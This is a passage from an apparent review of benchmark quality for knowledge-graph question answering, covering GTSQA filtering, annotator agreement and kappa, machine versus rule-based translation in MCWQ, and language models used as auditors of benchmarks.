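The competing team's own dataset, GTSQA, has 32,099 questions, also written by GPT-4.1 from Wikidata facts. Its program runs each query and discards the item if the stated answer is missing from the results, without trying to repair the query. Between 10% and 25% of candidates pass. The facts behind a question must also connect without forming a loop, which prevents questions that contain their own answer.

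After this check, another language model rewords each question to make it more natural, which can introduce new errors. In one of the paper's examples, the original question asks which film about baseball Clarence Brown produced for Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer, and the reworded version asks which one he directed. Brown both produced and directed *Angels in the Outfield*, so the answer is probably still correct, but the question no longer matches its query.

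The team also filtered the test questions with GPT-4o-mini. The model received each of the 1,630 reworded candidates with its supporting facts and had to answer correctly in both of two tries. If it failed, it tried the original wording. Of the candidates, 1,575 passed as reworded and 47 in their original wording, which left 1,622 test questions. The team dropped the other eight, six of them for ambiguous wording.

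The test set contains only questions that a small model from 2024 could answer from the supplied facts. This filter removed so few questions that it can't have made the test much easier. It is also a weak check on wording, because test questions come with about three facts on average, and a model can often pick the answer out of so few even if the question is badly phrased.

Three people from outside the project then rated 150 test questions, with two of them rating each one. The sample had five questions from each of 14 structures, meaning the ways in which facts can link the named entities to the answer, and 80 more drawn at random. These were the scales:

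| Property | Top rating | Middle rating | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | No issue: fluent, grammatical and reasonably natural | Minor issue: understandable, but awkward or with a small error | Major issue: ungrammatical, unnatural or hard to understand |
| Ambiguity | No issue: a single clear reading | Minor issue: some ambiguity, but one reading is clearly more plausible | Major issue: several plausible readings that could change the answer |
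| Match with the query | Yes: any differences are natural paraphrases | Mostly: a slightly changed condition, but the same facts to look up | No: a change that probably alters the facts or the answer |

For the match with the query, annotators could also choose "unsure".

Both annotators gave one of the two higher ratings to 92.0% of the questions for fluency, 92.7% for ambiguity and 92.0% for the match with the query. Longer questions got lower ratings. Annotators gave questions based on a single fact the top fluency rating 23 times out of 24. For chains of four facts, they rated the question a full match with its query only 9 times out of 14, and not a match twice. The sample over-represents rare structures, so its averages do not describe the whole test set.

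### Agreement beyond chance

The two annotators gave the same rating to 67.3% of the questions for fluency, 85.3% for ambiguity and 75.8% for the match with the query. These figures need a correction for chance, because two people who almost always choose the top rating will often agree even without reading the questions.

For fluency, 76.7% of all ratings were "no issue", 19.3% "minor issue" and 4.0% "major issue". Two people who assigned ratings at random in these proportions would agree 62.7% of the time. The usual correction, called kappa, divides the agreement above chance by the most that was possible:

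```
chance agreement = 0.767² + 0.193² + 0.040² = 0.627
kappa            = (0.673 − 0.627) / (1 − 0.627) = 0.12
```

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The table gives the same calculation for all three properties, along with how often the annotators found issues with the same questions. Any rating below the top one counts as an issue.

| | Fluency | Ambiguity | Match with the query |
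|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 67.3% | 85.3% | 75.8% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 62.7% | 84.4% | 74.1% |
| Kappa | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Ratings that noted an issue | 23% | 8% | 15% |
| Chance that the other annotator also noted one | 40% | 24% | 18% |

Kappa is a poor guide when nearly all ratings are good, so these low values alone don't show that the annotators were guessing. In Zhou and colleagues' audit of BIRD, the two students agreed about as often as the GTSQA annotators did on ambiguity, but their kappa was about 0.73. More than half of the 298 items in that audit were faulty, so chance alone would have produced agreement on only about 51%. For ambiguity in GTSQA, chance agreement is 84.4%, which leaves less than 16 points for improvement over chance. Even careful annotators would have a kappa close to 0 if every question were flawless and each annotator made a few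 random slips.

Kappa is undefined when all annotators give every item the same label, because chance agreement is then 100% and the formula divides zero by zero. This happened with *WorkSurface-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on office data, where three annotators read 200 items and unanimously approved every one on two of the six criteria.

The low values for GTSQA therefore show that the audit cannot reliably identify faulty questions, not that the questions are bad. The 92% figures are reasonable evidence that most are fine. At least one annotator noted some ambiguity in 22 questions, but both did so in only three. At least one annotator found a mismatch with the query in 40 questions, and both did so in four, when chance alone would have produced about three such overlaps. If the team had removed every question that one annotator flagged, another annotator would have kept most of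 them.

The paper stresses that no question received the lowest rating from both annotators on any property. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each property received only 11 or 12 lowest ratings. Even if these had fallen on questions at random, the chance of no overlap between the annotators would have been about 80% for each property.

A sample with more faults gives a better test of the annotators. For *On the Limits of Scale* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, three of the researchers labelled 127 questions and deliberately included many that a language model had flagged as badly annotated. Pairs of them agreed on 87% to 92% of the questions, and kappa for all three was 0.65. Like sampling by rule, this method can't show how common the faults are.

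### Checking translated questions

Translation can also introduce mismatches between a question and its query. *Compositional Generalization in Multilingual Semantic Parsing over Wikidata* presents MCWQ, a Wikidata version of CFQ with 124,187 questions in English, and uses Google Translate to produce versions in Hebrew, Kannada and Chinese.

The MCWQ team translated 155 test questions by hand and used BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100, to measure how closely the machine translations matched theirs. Hebrew scored 87.4, Chinese 82.8 and Kannada 76.6. One author per language also rated 40 translations from 1 to 5 for fluency and for preserving the meaning, and over 80% got at least 3 on both.

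As a control, a native English speaker rated the fluency of the English originals. Only 62% scored 3 or more, although all were grammatical. This rater was much harsher than CFQ's creators were on their own sample. The team noticed that some translations scored higher than the English, partly because the raters looked mainly for faults that translation might have caused.

Wang and Hershcovich (2023), in *On Evaluating Multilingual Compositional Generalization with Translated Datasets*, argued that Google Translate had distorted the meaning of many questions. One question is whether Erika Mann's spouse "executive produced" a film, but in the Chinese version "executive" describes the spouse. When they used Google to translate the dataset into Japanese, "What did [human] found" became a question about what the person had discovered.

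They replaced Google with rules, which was possible because a grammar already existed that covers every CFQ question. Their program parses the English sentence, reorders its parts for the other language and looks up the words in a dictionary, so the same phrase always gets the same treatment. They called the resulting Chinese and Japanese set MCWQ-R. The table compares the methods on 155 questions for BLEU and 42 for the ratings:

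| Language and method | BLEU | Meaning (1–5) | Fluency (1–5) | At least 3 on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese, rules | 97.1 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 100% |
| Japanese, Google | 45.1 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 71.4% |
| Chinese, rules | 94.4 | 4.9 | 4.2 | 100% |
| Chinese, Google | 47.2 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 71.4% |

The rules preserved the meaning much better but did not make the questions more fluent, partly because both methods started from the same awkward English.

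The BLEU scores exaggerate the difference. Google's Chinese translations scored 82.8 in the earlier paper and 47.2 in this one. Wang and Hershcovich explain that the MCWQ team translated its reference questions loosely, while they kept their own "faithful yet rigid". Rigid references favour systems that translate rigidly. Human ratings of the Chinese meaning differed less between the papers, at 4.0 and 3.6. Neither paper reports how much the raters agreed, and both teams judged their own translations.

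Models trained on the two translations provide separate evidence of quality. On a random split, a small multilingual model scored 98.4% on the rule-based Chinese translation and 91.8% on Google's, and the gap for Japanese was about the same. Google's errors vary from sentence to sentence, so a model cannot learn them all. As with CFQ itself, a wrong rule would not show up in the scores.

The rules have known faults. The program's input has placeholders instead of names, so nothing identifies the subject of "Was Kate Bush British" as a person, and the program produces a less natural Japanese expression. It also picked a reading at random for each of 322 question patterns whose English is ambiguous.

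A more important problem is that translation can make the set an easier test of new combinations even when each question is translated faithfully. Audits of single questions would not detect this. Some phrases that have several wordings in CFQ's English have only one natural wording in Chinese and Japanese, so the 105,461 English question patterns shrink to 98,431 in the rule-based Japanese. As a result, across the three MCD splits, 58 patterns in Japanese and 37 in Chinese occur in both training and test, compared with none in English. The same small model averaged 38.3% on the English splits, 56.3% on the rule-based Japanese and 51.1% on the rule-based Chinese.

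### Language models as auditors

By 2026, several teams were using language models to look for faults in existing tests. The simplest approach is to ask a model whether an item is sound. For BIRD, Zhou and colleagues used SALUS, in which four models from three companies each write a query for a question, and the program compares the results with those of the stored query. If the independent models' results match one another but differ from the stored query's, the stored query is probably wrong. SALUS also checks the form of the queries, such as whether a question that begins "how many" leads to a count, and learns which models are more reliable for each kind of query.

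In the random sample that Zhou and colleagues read themselves, SALUS found 62 of the 68 faulty items and wrongly flagged 15 sound ones. In the larger sample of 298, it found all 14 ambiguous questions and 127 of the 134 wrong queries. It did worse on faults in the data, catching only four of the seven cases where tables contradicted each other. All four models query the same database, so a fault there is unlikely to make them disagree with the stored query.

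For CFQ, such a method would probably flag the questions about "M0's actor", but it would not find the false marriages in Freebase.

Outside models are useful in audits because the people who build a test share its hidden assumptions. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used models to compare the instructions, reference solution and scoring program of each task in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks. Nine subject experts had helped review the tasks, but the comparison still revealed 12 defects, all of which the benchmark's makers later confirmed. In one task, the instructions name a file of heart recordings sampled at 1,000 Hz, but the reference solution reads a file sampled at 100 Hz. On 50 tasks from another set, five models together identified 20 of 24 faults that experts had corrected, for less than $15. The paper leaves the final decision on each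 finding to an expert.

That step is necessary because many of the faults that models report are doubtful. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, had Claude Opus 4.7 audit 34,285 tasks from 168 tests, and it reported a major fault in 25.7% of them. To check the method, they compared an audit by Claude Opus 4.6 with 21 faults that the maintainers of one test had fixed independently. The model found 14 of them, but ten of its 24 findings did not closely match any fix. Some of those ten may be real faults that the maintainers missed, so the 25.7% figure could be too high or too low.

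Models asked to judge questions can also be too lenient. In *On the Limits of Scale*, the researchers judged 15.7% of their 127 questions badly annotated or ambiguous, while GPT-5.4 flagged 2.6% and Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 10.5%. The model figures can't come from the same 127 questions, because neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of them. The researchers had also filled their sample with suspect questions, which partly explains the gap.

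*How Benchmark Graph Construction Shapes Multi-Hop KG Navigation* (2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol to read PathQuestion, a template-generated set, and found wording that specifies a person's gender where the stored relation does not. The paper does not treat the share of flagged questions as an error rate, because people had not checked them all. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, experts checked every reason a model gave for calling an item faulty, so the paper's error rates count only confirmed errors and would exclude any the model missed.

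### Which faults each check finds

Reading the rules remains the most efficient check where rules exist. When the MCWQ team moved CFQ to Wikidata, it found no relation there for art directors and used the one for composers instead. The paper describes replacing the names in the English questions but does not mention replacing the job titles. If "art director" stayed in the English, every question about art directors has a query about composers, which runs and returns an answer. A reader could spot this in one line of the conversion rules and then correct every affected question. GTSQA and KGQAGen-10k have no such rules, because a model wrote each question and query individually.

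| Check | Faults it tends to find | Faults it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Running the query | Queries that fail or return nothing, and answers that the database does not support | A query that does not match the question, false facts, unnatural wording |
| Searching the whole set by program | Answers stated in the question, patterns shared by training and test | Anything nobody thought to search for |
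| A language model as judge | Wrong queries, ambiguity, contradictions between parts of an item | Faults in the database, and faults that the models share |
| One reader | Odd wording, clear mismatches between question and query | Rare faults, and whatever the reader takes for granted |
| Several raters | One person's slips, and questions on which people disagree | Rare faults, and assumptions that all the raters share |
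| Reviewing the rules | A mistake that affects every question built with a rule | False facts, and odd results when sound rules combine |
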